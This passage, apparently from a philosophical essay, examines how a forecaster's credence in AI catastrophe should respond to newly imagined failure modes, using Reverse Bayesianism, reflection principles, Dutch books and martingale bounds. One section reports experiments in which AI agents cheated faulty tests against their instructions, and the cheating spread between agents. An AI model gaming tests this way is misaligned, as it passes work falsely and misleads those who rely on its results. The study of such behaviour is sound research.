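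The rise to 12% is a reasonable response to the discovery, but it shows that her 9% was an estimate of something narrower than C. If she knew her list was incomplete, she could have added some probability for unlisted scenarios. A forecaster who is unsure whether she got her figure for C by adding up the probabilities of her scenarios can ask whether it would have been lower if one of them had never occurred to her. If it would have been just as high, she did not get it that way.

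A new scenario can still change a general estimate. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, describes two ways this can happen, both using the example of a quiz contestant called Jill. In one, Jill has to say in which historical period Offa of Mercia ruled. She has no idea, so she assigns each period a credence based on how much of the past 2,000 years she thinks it covers. She thinks the Middle Ages lasted 650 years, so she gives them 32.5%. A friend then mentions the distinction between the early, high and late Middle Ages, and Jill realises that the period must have begun earlier than she thought. She corrects its length to 900 years and, using the same method, raises her credence to 45%.

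Later, Jill has to name the century in which the Treaty of Rapallo was signed. She gives each of four centuries 25%, since they are equally long. The friend tells her that the League of Nations was founded in 1920 to promote cooperation between countries. Jill divides the twentieth century at that date, decides that treaties were probably more common afterwards, and raises her credence in the twentieth century. This time she has given up her method of assigning credence by length. Romanovskiy suggests that someone in her position should investigate further, if she can, before settling on new figures.

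A new scenario could also give a forecaster who relies on a base rate a reason to change her estimate, by exposing a fault in how she reached it. Thinking about military escalation might remind her of past nuclear false alarms that she should have counted as near misses, in which case she would keep her method and get a higher estimate. Thinking about bad behaviour that spreads between systems might instead convince her that the history of single inventions is the wrong comparison, and then she would need a new method. Simply adding the scenario to the list would not be enough reason to change her estimate.

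### Attitudes to possibilities one has not thought of

Mahtani explains the difference between the flat and the coin in another way. Unlike Bradley, she thinks a person can have an attitude towards a proposition they cannot bring to mind, much as someone can know the answer to a quiz question without being able to recall it. Such an attitude is dispositional, meaning it shows in what the person would do or feel under the right conditions.

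Mahtani's evidence is a variation on the flat example. The guest is in the kitchen running the tap, which interferes with the shower, and the singer shouts to the landlord that he and Bob are tenants and have rights. If this is the guest's first visit and the building looks like shared accommodation, the guest will be only mildly surprised. If he is a close friend who has often stayed in what he took to be a home for two, he will be astonished. OTHER had not occurred to him in either version. Mahtani argues that if he had no attitude at all towards it, nothing about his psychology would explain why he is more surprised in one version than in the other.

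Mahtani allows that the hidden attitude might be a credence, which would show in the bets the guest would accept, or might be an attitude of another kind. If it is a credence, ordinary conditionalising can explain much of how his credences change. The tone of the singing might suggest a stranger, and so raise his credence in TENANT while bringing OTHER to mind. A glimpse of a Stonehenge coin brings STONEHENGE to mind but has no bearing on TAILS. Mahtani admits that changes without any new evidence are harder to explain, but she points out that they trouble Bayesians even where awareness stays the same. For example, a philosopher may think about three propositions for some time before she sees how they are related, and then change her credences without gaining any new evidence.

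If Mahtani is right, a forecaster's stated figure may leave out part of what she believes about C. If she hears of the military escalation scenario, feels no surprise and at once gives it 2%, she may have been disposed to accept bets on it all along. Her figure of 10% would then have been a poor report of her opinion, and raising it to 12% would correct the report.

This explanation has limits. The guest already understands what a tenant is and could have thought of a second one at any time, whereas *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott 2018) concerns a deeper kind of unawareness, in which a person lacks the concepts needed to entertain a proposition at all. Its example is Iggy, a member of an isolated tribe that has never heard of kangaroos. It would be odd to credit Iggy with an opinion, even a hidden one, about how far north the eastern grey kangaroo lives, and he will not reach the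 distinction he is missing by reasoning with the concepts he has. Mahtani herself sets aside cases that involve radically new concepts. Military escalation does not involve any, because anyone who has heard of missiles and false alarms can think of it. But some future AI failure modes may depend on concepts that nobody has yet, just as nobody before the late nineteenth century had the concept of an electron.

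Beliefs that the guest is fully aware of could also explain his surprise. The close friend believes that Bob and the landlord tell him everything, and the first-time visitor believes that he is in shared accommodation. Each can apply his belief to OTHER as soon as he hears of it. Similarly, the woman consciously believes that the coin is fair, which is enough to keep her credence in TAILS at 0.5. On this account, the two examples look alike only because Mahtani's tables leave out the beliefs that support the credences. Whichever explanation is better, the forecaster has to know what supported her old credences, as well as what they were, to tell whether and how a new scenario should change her credence in C.

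### Discoveries that bring evidence

Some defenders of Reverse Bayesianism divide the troublesome cases into two stages. First a person becomes aware of a new possibility, which leaves the ratios between their old probabilities unchanged, and then they learn something that changes those ratios. Steele and Stefánsson reject this division for their own examples because the film-goer has learned nothing that could account for the second stage. But the division is useful when people receive evidence along with a new idea, as they often do.

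Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) models such cases. A patient knows that he has one of three diseases, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that the third disease comes in two variants and that his test results rule out one of them. The patient could not have conditionalised on this in advance, since he had never heard of the variants. In Piermont's model, he first extends his old credences to the new possibilities, for example by giving 1/8 to each variant. He then conditionalises on what the doctor has ruled out, dividing the remaining credences by 7/8 to get 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The first disease is still twice as likely as the second, and the third has fallen from 25% to about 14%.

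If the doctor had told him only that the variants existed, the second step would have changed nothing and he would have kept his old credences. Piermont shows that Reverse Bayesianism for refinements is exactly this special case. The model therefore assumes that extending one's credences leaves the old ones unchanged, and gives no independent argument for this. Piermont also accepts that a new idea can itself be informative. In his example, a card player thinks his opponent is irrational, then discovers that the game has two variants. The player learns nothing about the rules of either, but it now seems more likely to him that the opponent is playing sensibly by different rules.

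When the evidence concerns a distinction that cuts across all of a person's old possibilities, the model puts almost no limit on where her credences may go. The only requirement is that anything she had ruled out stays ruled out. Suppose a forecaster at 10% has never considered whether AI agents, programs that plan and act with little human direction, pick up rule-breaking from one another. She hears the idea, gives it 40%, and extends her credences in one of these ways:

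| Her view of the connection | C if rule-breaking spreads | C if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| It makes catastrophe more likely | 16% | 6% |
| It makes no difference | 10% | 10% |
| It shows up early and puts developers on guard | 7% | 12% |

In each row her overall credence in C is still 10%, so the idea alone has not changed it. If she then learns that rule-breaking spreads, her credence becomes 16%, 10% or 7%, depending on the row.

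In November 2026 she could have learned of the idea and the evidence at the same time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and would fail a correct program. They could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that could see teammates' work, 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

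In a further experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheating agent in each and labelled no work as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

This is strong evidence that cheating can spread between agents, but much weaker evidence for C. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Some results are reassuring. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases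 in which it saw an accepted cheat.

A forecaster who raises her credence in C after reading these results may be right to do so, even if the idea of the failure mode alone would not have changed her general estimate. She is responding to how the agents behaved. If all the models had behaved like Claude Opus 5.5, she would have learned about the same failure mode from the same experiments but had a reason to worry about it less.

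## Why expected credence should still match present credence

There seems to be no general rule for how a person's credences should change when she becomes aware of a new possibility. Steele and Stefánsson reject such rules, but they think a norm applies earlier, when a person predicts that her awareness will grow. This norm, Awareness Reflection, relates her present credences to the credences she expects to have later. If they are right, a forecaster is not free to expect her credence in C to go up, even if hearing of a failure mode could reasonably move it up, down or not at all.

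### Deferring to a more aware self

In Steele and Stefánsson's example, a man is choosing between a day at the beach and a day on the couch. He gives sunny weather and cloudy weather a credence of 0.4 each. He suspects that he has left out some other kind of weather, which is in fact mist, and gives this catch-all the remaining 0.2. Suppose he expects to become more confident in the catch-all once he can say what is in it. Steele and Stefánsson think he should then raise his credence in it now. He expects his later self to have the same information, to reason just as well and to have thought of one more possibility, so he has no reason to prefer his present opinion. He may think that his credence could rise, but he should also think that it could fall, and the possible rises and falls should balance on average.

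The same reasoning applies to the forecaster. Her later self is in effect a colleague who has all her evidence, shares her judgement and has also heard of next year's failure modes. She would want to know such a colleague's credence in C and would probably adopt it.

Steele and Stefánsson limit the norm to cases in which greater awareness is the only change a person expects. This excludes forgetting and epistemic interference, such as a mind-altering drug. Halpern's *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* describes someone who has just seen a coin land heads and knows that she will have forgotten the result in a year. Her credence in heads will then be 50%, but that gives her no reason to be less than certain today. In a real year, the forecaster will also read new evidence about AI. The norm still applies, because a later self with more evidence as well as more awareness is an even better adviser.

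### From the formula to the average

Let P stand for the forecaster's present credences and P⁺ for a set of credences she might have after her awareness has grown. Steele and Stefánsson also use P⁺ as the name of a proposition, that these credences will in fact be hers and that she will otherwise be as rational and well informed as she is today. Awareness Reflection is then

P(A | P⁺) = P⁺(A)

Her credence in C should be 30% on the supposition that greater awareness will bring it to 30%. This is van Fraassen's formula with a narrower condition. P⁺ has to cover only the propositions in her present algebra. Next year she may also have credences about failure modes that she can't describe today, but the formula doesn't use them.

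She will rarely know which credences she will end up with. Suppose she considers three possibilities:

| Later credence in C | Her present credence that she will have it | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.5 | 3% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 3% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 4% |
| Expected credence | | 10% |

Call the candidates P₁⁺, P₂⁺ and so on. The expectation form then follows in the same way as it did from van Fraassen's formula:

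P(A) = Σ P(Pᵢ⁺) · Pᵢ⁺(A)

With the figures in the table, her credence in C today must be 10%.

The derivation works only if the candidates are mutually exclusive, cover every case and each have a probability above zero. The forecaster has to be certain that nothing will interfere with her judgement, because otherwise the candidates don't cover the cases in which something does. She must also have a definite credence in propositions such as "greater awareness will take me to 20%". Finally, C has to stay in her algebra with the same meaning, as premises 1 and 2 require.

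Steele and Stefánsson show that the conditional formula also follows from the average, provided that she will be certain of her own credences when she has them. The averages have to match for every proposition in her algebra, because a match for C alone could be a coincidence. Suppose she gives C 20% today and thinks she is equally likely to be at 10% or 30% next year, so the average matches. She might still treat a higher later credence as evidence against C, giving C 25% on the supposition that she will be at 10% and 15% on the supposition that she will be at 30%. The averages then fail to match for the proposition "C is true and I will be at 30%". Her credence in it today is 0.5 × 0.15, or 7.5%. Her expected later credence in it is 0.5 × 0.30, or 15%, since she will give it 30% if she is at 30% and 0 if she is not.

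### Predictions and actual changes

Awareness Reflection constrains what a person now expects her later credences to be, not what they turn out to be. If the forecaster hears of military escalation and her credence becomes 40%, a figure that isn't in her table, she predicted poorly but hasn't violated the principle. Mahtani's guest didn't violate it either when his credence that a tenant was singing rose from 0.5 to 0.6 after he thought of a second tenant, because he had formed no expectation about thinking of one.

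Fuchs and Schack, two physicists who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief, give a more extreme example in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011). An experimenter has built an optical device and forgotten the angle of a filter inside it. To work out the angle, he measures the polarisation of 4,000 photons and writes down a 0 or a 1 for each. About half are zeros, so if he conditionalises on his results he will bet at close to even odds on the next one. Then he notices that his digits match the first 4,000 binary digits of pi. He becomes 99% confident that the next photon will match the next digit of pi, and wonders whether a colleague is playing a joke on him. His new credence is far from what conditionalising recommends, but Fuchs and Schack argue that he is not incoherent. Coherence is a condition on the beliefs he has at one time,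 including his beliefs about what he will believe later, and at the start he did not foresee this change.

They make the same point about money. An investor buys 500 shares at $20, changes his mind about the company overnight and sells them at $18. He has lost $1,000, but he may have acted sensibly on both days. Paying $20 would have been foolish, though, if he had been certain that he would consider $18 a fair price the next day. A forecaster who gives C 10% now but expects to give it 15% later makes the opposite mistake, like an investor who sells a share for $18 when he expects to value it at $20 tomorrow.

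### A sure loss from an expected rise

The investor in that comparison is certain about tomorrow's price, while the forecaster may think only that her credence will probably rise. A bookmaker can still be sure of making money from her. This is a Dutch book argument, the kind van Fraassen used to support his original principle. Steele and Stefánsson work through the case of a person who expects her credence to fall and note that the same strategy works in reverse for one who expects it to rise.

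Let R be the proposition that greater awareness will take the forecaster's credence in C to 30%. She gives R 50%, and thinks that she will otherwise stay at 10%, so her expected credence is 20%. But she gives C only 10% today, and she would still give it 10% on the supposition that R is true. The bookmaker offers her three transactions, using tickets that pay $1 if C is true:

1. Today, she sells the bookmaker a ticket for 10 cents. If R turns out to be false, the sale lapses and she returns the money. She considers this fair because she gives C 10% on the supposition of R.
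2. Today, she pays 10 cents for a bet that returns 20 cents if R is true. She considers this fair because she gives R 50%.
3. If R is true, she buys a ticket on C from the bookmaker for 30 cents. By then she gives C 30%, so this seems fair too.

The table gives her gains and losses in cents:

| | R and C true | R true, C false | R false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket sold | −90 | +10 | 0 |
| Bet on R | +10 | +10 | −10 |
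| Ticket bought | +70 | −30 | 0 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If R is true, she sells a ticket for 10 cents and buys an identical one for 30, which costs her 20 cents. The bet on R pays her 10 cents if R is true and costs her 10 cents if R is false. In every case she loses 10 cents, which is the probability of R multiplied by the gap between the two credences (0.5 × 20 cents). The bookmaker needs to know her credences but nothing about AI that she doesn't know.

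Her loss doesn't depend on whether anyone could collect on a bet after a catastrophe, because the two tickets on C cancel out as soon as she has bought the second. A dollar might be worth less to her after a catastrophe, which would lower the prices at which she was willing to trade. But as long as it was worth something, she would still sell the first ticket for less than she later paid for the second.

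The philosopher David Christensen objected that an argument like this proves too much. Suppose a husband and wife share a bank account, and he gives some event a 10% probability while she gives it 30%. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from him at his price and sell one to her at her higher price, so their account is sure to lose money. Yet it seems absurd that marriage should require them to have the same credences. Fuchs and Schack accept the comparison, but reply that the couple do have a reason to discuss their disagreement. On their view, a Dutch book shows that credences conflict, but not whose should change.

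Huttegger (2013) takes a similar view in *In Defense of Reflection*, following the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The problem is that the person has put different prices on equivalent bets. The possible loss of money is only a symptom, and she may have good reasons to leave the inconsistency alone. On this reading, the forecaster can infer from her 10-cent loss that something is wrong with her present credence, her prediction or her trust in her later self, but not which of them to change. The comparison with the couple also shows how much the Dutch book depends on deference. A husband can think his wife is misinformed, but a forecaster who accepts premise 4 has already agreed that her later self will be at least as good a judge of C.

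### The argument from accuracy

Huttegger has another argument, which doesn't involve bets. It scores a credence in C by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if C is true and 0 if C is false, so a lower score is better. On the supposition of R, the forecaster in the Dutch book gives C 10%. She therefore expects a credence of 30% to score 0.10 × 0.7² + 0.90 × 0.3², or 0.13, and a credence of 10% to score 0.10 × 0.9² + 0.90 × 0.1², or 0.09. Given R, she expects moving to 30% to make her less accurate. She can't consistently believe this and also regard the later figure as her best estimate. Huttegger proves that a person avoids this conflict only if her credences satisfy the conditional form of reflection.

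The proof covers what the philosopher Brian Skyrms calls black-box learning, in which a person cannot say beforehand what she will learn, perhaps because she is only going to think about a topic for a while. Huttegger sets aside cases in which people learn things they cannot yet grasp, which may include new failure modes. But the calculation uses only C and the forecaster's later credence in C, and she can grasp both today.

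A similar calculation, based on a result that Pettigrew discusses, helps to explain why planning a change can be a fault even when making it is not. Suppose she is certain to be at 10% this year and 30% next year, without any new evidence. Her scores over the two years will total 1.30 if C is true and 0.10 if it is false. If she were at 20% in both years, they would total 1.28 or 0.08, which is better either way. So if she could choose both figures in advance, she should not choose 10% and 30%. But next year she can't change this year's figure. She can only choose whether to stay at 10% or move, and moving to 30% will give her a better score if C is true.

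### A weaker version for missing credences

The Dutch book works only if the forecaster has a price for every transaction. If she has never considered whether her credence in C will be 30% next year (R), or has no credence in R, then P(C | R) has no value and cannot equal 30%. The same problem arises if she gives R a probability of zero.

Steele and Stefánsson therefore suggest a weaker version, which they explain most clearly in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (2022), a paper about life-changing decisions such as becoming a parent. On this version, a person's present evaluation, conditional on her later having a certain evaluation with greater awareness, should be neither higher nor lower than that later evaluation. If both are numbers, they must be equal. If she has no such present evaluation, she still meets the condition, because she has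 no opinion that could conflict with the later one.

This makes the norm easier to satisfy, and perhaps easier to avoid. In the same paper, Steele and Stefánsson say that a related principle about the value of outcomes "may rarely be applicable", because a person has to consider her possible later attitudes and expect no change for the worse. They think she can predict her later credences without being able to predict the discoveries behind them, though a critic could deny this. But a forecaster who says she expects her credence to be 15% next year can't avoid the norm by saying she has no idea what it will be, because if that's true, she should withdraw the prediction.

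### Less demanding than Reverse Bayesianism

Awareness Reflection might look like another way of insisting that new ideas should leave old credences alone. The man who is thinking of going to the beach shows that it is not. Suppose he thinks that his credences are equally likely to change in either of two ways once he becomes aware of the missing kind of weather:

| | Now | Later, if he comes to favour sun | Later, if he comes to favour cloud | Expected |
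|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Cloudy | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Something else | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

His expected credences match his present ones, so he satisfies Awareness Reflection. But he is equally confident of sunny and cloudy weather today, and he is certain that he will become three times as confident of one as of the other. Reverse Bayesianism, taken as a rule about which changes to plan for, forbids this because it requires the ratio between the two credences to stay the same.

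Anyone who plans to follow Reverse Bayesianism will automatically satisfy Awareness Reflection. A person who anticipates a new possibility already has an event that includes it. The man has his catch-all, and Piermont similarly suggests setting aside an event for whatever is "not yet understood", which each discovery then divides. The anticipated growth is therefore a refinement, and Reverse Bayesianism leaves every old credence unchanged in a refinement. If a person is sure that their credences will not change, their expected credences equal their present ones.

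The difference can affect what people do. Someone who dislikes being unsure of his own future opinions might stay at home, because by the time he reaches the beach he might think cloud three times as likely as sun. He wouldn't have this worry if he planned to keep the ratio fixed.

Steele and Stefánsson treat the gap between the two norms as a further reason to doubt Reverse Bayesianism, since their Dutch book supports only Awareness Reflection. Because of this gap, the argument against an expected rise in C doesn't depend on Reverse Bayesianism, which has well-known counterexamples. A forecaster at 10% can think that next year's discoveries are equally likely to lower her credence to 2% or raise it to 18%, but not that they are equally likely to leave it at 10% or raise it to 18%, since her expected credence would then be 14%.

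### Pettigrew's three norms

Pettigrew is less confident that there are useful norms here. He takes six arguments that philosophers have given for conditionalising on new evidence and asks what each supports when a person's awareness grows instead. The arguments all lead to the same rule for new evidence, but to three different norms for growing awareness, which he calls Anything Goes, Conservatism and the Weak Reflection Principle. The six arguments form three pairs, each with one argument about the practical results of having certain credences and one about their accuracy.

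Peter Brown and, separately, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argue for conditionalising by comparing plans for responding to evidence. They show that conditionalising is the plan with the best expected result. To calculate a plan's expected result, a person needs to know what she would believe if she followed it in each situation she considers possible. This is easy when the evidence is the result of a safety test, because in every possibility where the system fails the test, she will learn that it failed. But her possibilities don't specify which failure modes people will think of, so she can't calculate an expected result for any plan. The arguments therefore rule out no plan, which leaves Anything Goes, which puts no constraint on her new credences.

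Another pair, based on an argument by J. Dmitri Gallow, uses a person's present credences to judge the credences she might adopt. By the squared-distance score, where lower is better, someone who gives C 10% expects that credence to score 0.0900 and a credence of 12% to score 0.0904. Her own credence always has the best expected score. New evidence can change this, because she stops caring about how her credences would score in possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. A new idea rules nothing out, so 10% still seems best and she should keep it, which is what Conservatism requires. The argument supports Conservatism only for refinements, because in an expansion her old credences don't cover all the possibilities she has to consider.

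Pettigrew thinks Conservatism is too strict. The argument for it assumes that a person's old credences keep their authority after she becomes aware of a new possibility. He thinks they can lose it, and that this tends to happen when she realises she would have started with different credences if she had known of the possibility from the beginning. She is then free to choose new ones. Usually this affects only a few of her opinions. For example, someone who learns of a new political position may rethink his beliefs about a friend's politics, but he will not rethink his estimate of how many white rhinos are left.

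The remaining pair develops a Dutch book argument by David Lewis and supports the Weak Reflection Principle. A person's present credences must be a mixture of the credences she might come to have. If P stands for her present credences and P₁⁺ to Pₙ⁺ for the possible later ones, there must be weights λ₁ to λₙ, none of them negative and together equal to 1, such that for every proposition A in her present algebra

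P(A) = λ₁ · P₁⁺(A) + … + λₙ · Pₙ⁺(A)

This looks almost the same as the formula for expected credence, but the weights can be any numbers that give the correct sum.

Pettigrew calls the principle "slightly toothless" because it allows very strange plans. Suppose a man has credence 1/2 that his friend Jan is on the political left and 1/2 that she is on the right. If he learns that the left divides into socialists and communists, he plans to lower his credence that she is on the left to 5/12. If he learns that the right divides into social and fiscal conservatives, he plans to lower his credence that she is on the right to 5/12. Nothing seems to justify these plans, but the two changes cancel out when weighted equally, so he satisfies the principle.

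The problem is worse when we use the principle to test changes people have already made. Suppose the forecaster hears of one new failure mode and goes from 10% to 60%. She can say there was a 10/11 chance that she would instead have made some other discovery that took her to 5%, since 1/11 of 60% plus 10/11 of 5% is 10%. She could defend almost any change this way.

### Where the weights come from

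The forecaster who lost 10 cents is at 10%, and thinks she is equally likely to stay there or move to 30%. The Weak Reflection Principle, applied to C by itself, allows her to give a weight of 1 to staying and 0 to moving, which makes the mixture 10%. Awareness Reflection requires her to use her own probabilities as the weights, which makes the mixture 20%.

If a person's present credence in a single proposition must be a weighted average of her possible later credences, but the weights can be chosen freely, it can take any value in the range of those later credences. Van Fraassen's General Reflection Principle allows the same range. Halpern proves a version of reflection in which the weights need not be the person's own probabilities, but he needs such weights for people who lose track of time. When people know what time it is and forget nothing, the weights are the probabilities they give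 to the evidence they might receive.

The Weak Reflection Principle itself fixes the weights for a person who has credences about her later credences, because it then applies to R, the proposition that she will be at 30%, as well as to C. Her credence in R today is 0.5. Next year she will know her own credence in C, so her credence in R will be 1 if she is at 30% and 0 if she is at 10%. A mixture of 1 and 0 equals 0.5 only if the weight on being at 30% is 0.5. The same weights have to work for every proposition, so the mixture for C must be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10%, or 20%, and her present 10% violates even Pettigrew's principle.

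This makes sense in terms of bets, because in Pettigrew's version of the Dutch book the bookmaker can offer only bets on propositions in the agent's algebra. If R is one of them, he can add the 10-cent bet on R, which turns her possible loss into a certain one.

Pettigrew assumes that people have no credences about how their awareness will grow, because considering a specific new possibility already makes them aware of it. This is true of failure modes, since a forecaster can't wonder whether someone will think of military escalation without thinking of it herself. But she can consider whether her credence in C will be 30% next year without thinking of any new failure mode. So his objection that the principle imposes no real constraint doesn't apply to someone with definite expectations about her later credence in C, such as the forecaster who expects it to rise.

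The extra constraint also affects his own example. If the man thinks he is nine times as likely to find a division on the left as on the right, his expected credence that Jan is on the left is 0.9 × 5/12 + 0.1 × 7/12, or about 43%. His present credence of 50% is then inconsistent with his plan. If he thinks the two discoveries are equally likely, his plan satisfies Awareness Reflection, though it is as strange as before. Steele and Stefánsson accept this consequence, since they allow a person to predict even radical changes in her credences as long as their expected value equals her present credence.

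Given his point about authority, the forecaster could also reply that she expects some discovery to make her abandon her 10% estimate, and that she will probably settle on a higher figure when it does. Pettigrew allows that several credences can be rational responses to the same evidence, so she might see this as switching from one reasonable opinion to another. In that case she has no reason to defer to her later self, and the higher figure doesn't show that she is underestimating the risk today. If she instead thinks the discovery would expose a mistake in her starting point, and she can already tell that the mistake makes her figure too low, she can begin to correct it now.

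## Which expected rises are ruled out and which are not

The reflection principle restricts the average of the credences the forecaster might have next year, but she can still think that her credence will probably rise. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will report the result. Her credence has a 99% chance of rising by one percentage point, to 100%, and a 1% chance of dropping to 0. Her expected credence is 99%, so she has no reason to raise her current credence before she opens the paper.

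### Few hidden failure modes or many

A forecaster can be in a similar position with failure modes that nobody has found yet, because finding one is evidence about how many others there are. Suppose she thinks that AI systems have either few hidden failure modes or many, and she considers these equally likely. She gives the following credences:

| | If few | If many | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes catastrophe (C) | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
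| Someone finds a new failure mode this year | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If someone finds a new failure mode, her credence that there are many becomes 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6, or 0.75. Assume that the discovery bears on C only through what it indicates about the number of hidden failure modes. Her credence in C is then

0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.275

If nobody finds one, her credence that there are many falls to 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.125, and her credence in C is

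0.125 × 0.35 + 0.875 × 0.05 = 0.0875

Her expected credence is 0.6 × 0.275 + 0.4 × 0.0875 = 0.20, the same as today. She thinks there is a 60% chance that her credence will rise by 7.5 points and a 40% chance that it will fall by 11.25 points. She can work this out without having any idea what the failure mode might be.

The calculation depends on her lowering her credence after a year without a discovery. If she planned to move to 27.5% after a discovery but stay at 20% otherwise, her expected credence would be 24.5%, and the reflection principle would rule that out because it is higher than her current 20%.

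A forecaster whose list of failure modes has grown every year may be almost certain that it will grow again. Suppose the chance of a discovery is 0.9 if there are few hidden failure modes and 1 if there are many. A discovery is then 95% likely, but it raises her credence in C only from 20% to 20.8%, because she would probably have seen one either way. A year without a discovery would convince her that there are few, and her credence would drop to 5%. Different numbers could not make the likely rise much bigger, because her credence can fall by at most 20 points. If there is a 95% chance that it will rise, the average rise can be at most 20 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about one point.

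Carlsmith describes another kind of probable rise, using an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A passenger in a boat is 80% confident there is a waterfall two miles downriver. If there isn't, a sign after one mile will say so. She thinks a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her credence that she will die is 8%. There is an 80% chance that she won't see the sign, in which case her credence will rise to 10% after the first mile. So she will probably become more worried about dying, even though she thinks she probably won't die.

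Some views of AI have this structure. Someone might think that very advanced AI will probably arrive by 2070, and that if it does, there is a small chance of catastrophe. She will worry more as its arrival becomes more certain, and less if it turns out to be safe. But the waterfall example explains a rise of only two points. A passenger whose credence jumps to 50% when she sees no sign must have learned something else or made a mistake. The example also assumes that the passenger can't hear from a mile away whether the waterfall is big. If early signs of danger or safety are available, her credence may start to fall sooner.

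### A residual for scenarios not yet listed

The forecaster in the few-or-many model estimates the probability of C as a whole. A forecaster who gets 9% by adding up the scenarios she has listed can more easily end up expecting a rise that violates the reflection principle. Suppose she expects people to think of two more scenarios this year and plans to add 3 percentage points to her total for each. Her estimate is now 9%, but she expects it to become 15%, and nothing in her plan could lower it to compensate.

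She can repair the estimate with a residual, which is the credence that catastrophe comes about by some sub-scenario not yet listed. If she expects the missing scenarios to be worth 6%, she should include that 6% now:

| | Listed scenarios | Residual | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her original estimate | 9% | none | 9% |
| With a residual | 9% | 6% | 15% |
| After one discovery | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| After both discoveries | 15% | 0% | 15% |

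When someone thinks of a scenario of the expected size, she moves 3% from the residual to that scenario and leaves the total unchanged. The list of scenarios gets longer and more alarming, but her total already included the new scenario's probability.

A discovery can still change the total if it surprises her. C will rise to 17% if the second scenario turns out to be worth 5%, and fall to 13% if it is worth only 1%. She may also be unsure whether there will be any discoveries. Suppose the two discoveries each have an independent 50% chance, and she would take a failed search to mean that the scenario doesn't exist. Her residual should then be 3%, which puts C at 12%. If the first search succeeds, her listed scenarios add up to 12% and she keeps a residual of 1.5% for the other, so C rises to 13.5%. If it fails, C falls to 10.5%.

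The residual must cover every discovery she expects, however far off. It is zero in the last row of the table, which makes sense only if she thinks the list will be complete by then. If she expects to find another scenario in ten years that adds 2 percentage points, her probability should be 17% today. The 6% in the table is also an assumption, and estimating it is much harder than adding it.

She can't keep both the 9% and her plan to add 3% for each new scenario. If she has reasons for the 9% that don't depend on her list, she could drop the plan instead.

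### How far a credence can be expected to climb

The credences of someone who conditionalises are a martingale, meaning that their expected later value always equals their present value. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) also proves the converse, that any spread of later credences whose average equals the present one could result from some possible evidence. So the average is the only restriction on what someone who will conditionalise may expect of her later credences. This restriction is stricter than it may seem, especially for people with low credences.

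In the 2023 essay, Carlsmith points out that a person should assign a probability of at most 1/x to her credence ever growing by a factor of x. Someone whose credence in AI catastrophe is 1% should think she has at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2% and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%.

To see why, suppose she is at 1% but thinks there is a 60% chance that she will reach 2% at some point. If she does reach 2%, the principle will apply to her again, so from then on her expected final credence will be at least 2%. If she doesn't, her final credence can't be lower than 0. Today, therefore, her expected final credence is at least 0.60 × 2%, or 1.2%, which is more than 1%. In general, if p is her present credence and b is some higher level,

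p ≥ b × P(her credence ever reaches b)

and dividing by b shows that the chance of ever reaching b is at most p/b. The limit applies to her whole future, so she can't avoid it by saying that she will be worried for only a month or two.

She may be able to come very close to the limit. *Fluctuations of Martingales and Winning Probabilities of Game Contestants* (Aldous and Shkolnikov, 2012) considers contests in which information emerges gradually, so that each contestant's probability of winning changes without jumps until it reaches 0 or 1. The chance that a probability now at x will reach b before it reaches 0 is then exactly x/b. If no contestant starts above 50%, an average of two will reach 50% at some point, although only one can win. Similarly, if evidence about C emerges gradually until the truth is known, a forecaster at 20% has a 40% chance of reaching 50%, and in half of those cases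 C will not happen. If catastrophe would come without warning, her chance of ever reaching 50% is lower, since she would pass it only by jumping straight to 100%.

Carlsmith applies the limit to the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million, which Thorstad has since called too generous. Someone with that credence should think there is at most a 0.01% chance that it will ever exceed 0.2%. Carlsmith also describes a sceptic who gives catastrophe less than one chance in a thousand because the argument for it has not appeared in a journal like *Nature*. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that such a paper will appear, and that it would raise her credence above 1%, her credence should already be above one in a thousand.

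The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, because their credence in survival is also a martingale. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.99% should give at most a 1% chance to ever falling as low as 99%. But no similar limit applies to how likely a small credence is to halve. A forecaster at 10% can be 90% confident that she will fall to 5%, as long as she thinks she will otherwise rise to 55%.

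Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled soon after he published it as 5% in 2021. By the limit, he should have thought such a rise less than 50% likely, and he isn't sure he received enough new evidence to justify it. He thinks he may have been wrong. In that case, he says, it is better to admit the mistake than to hold the new estimate down to keep it consistent with the old one.

He also warns against applying the limit mechanically to very small probabilities. If someone presses you for the probability that the next president will be a potato, you might say one in 10^50, then change it to one in 10^40 a second later. The limit implies you should have given that change at most a one in ten billion chance. But you had no view about what you would say next, and you had hardly thought about the first number.

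### If the catastrophe is coming

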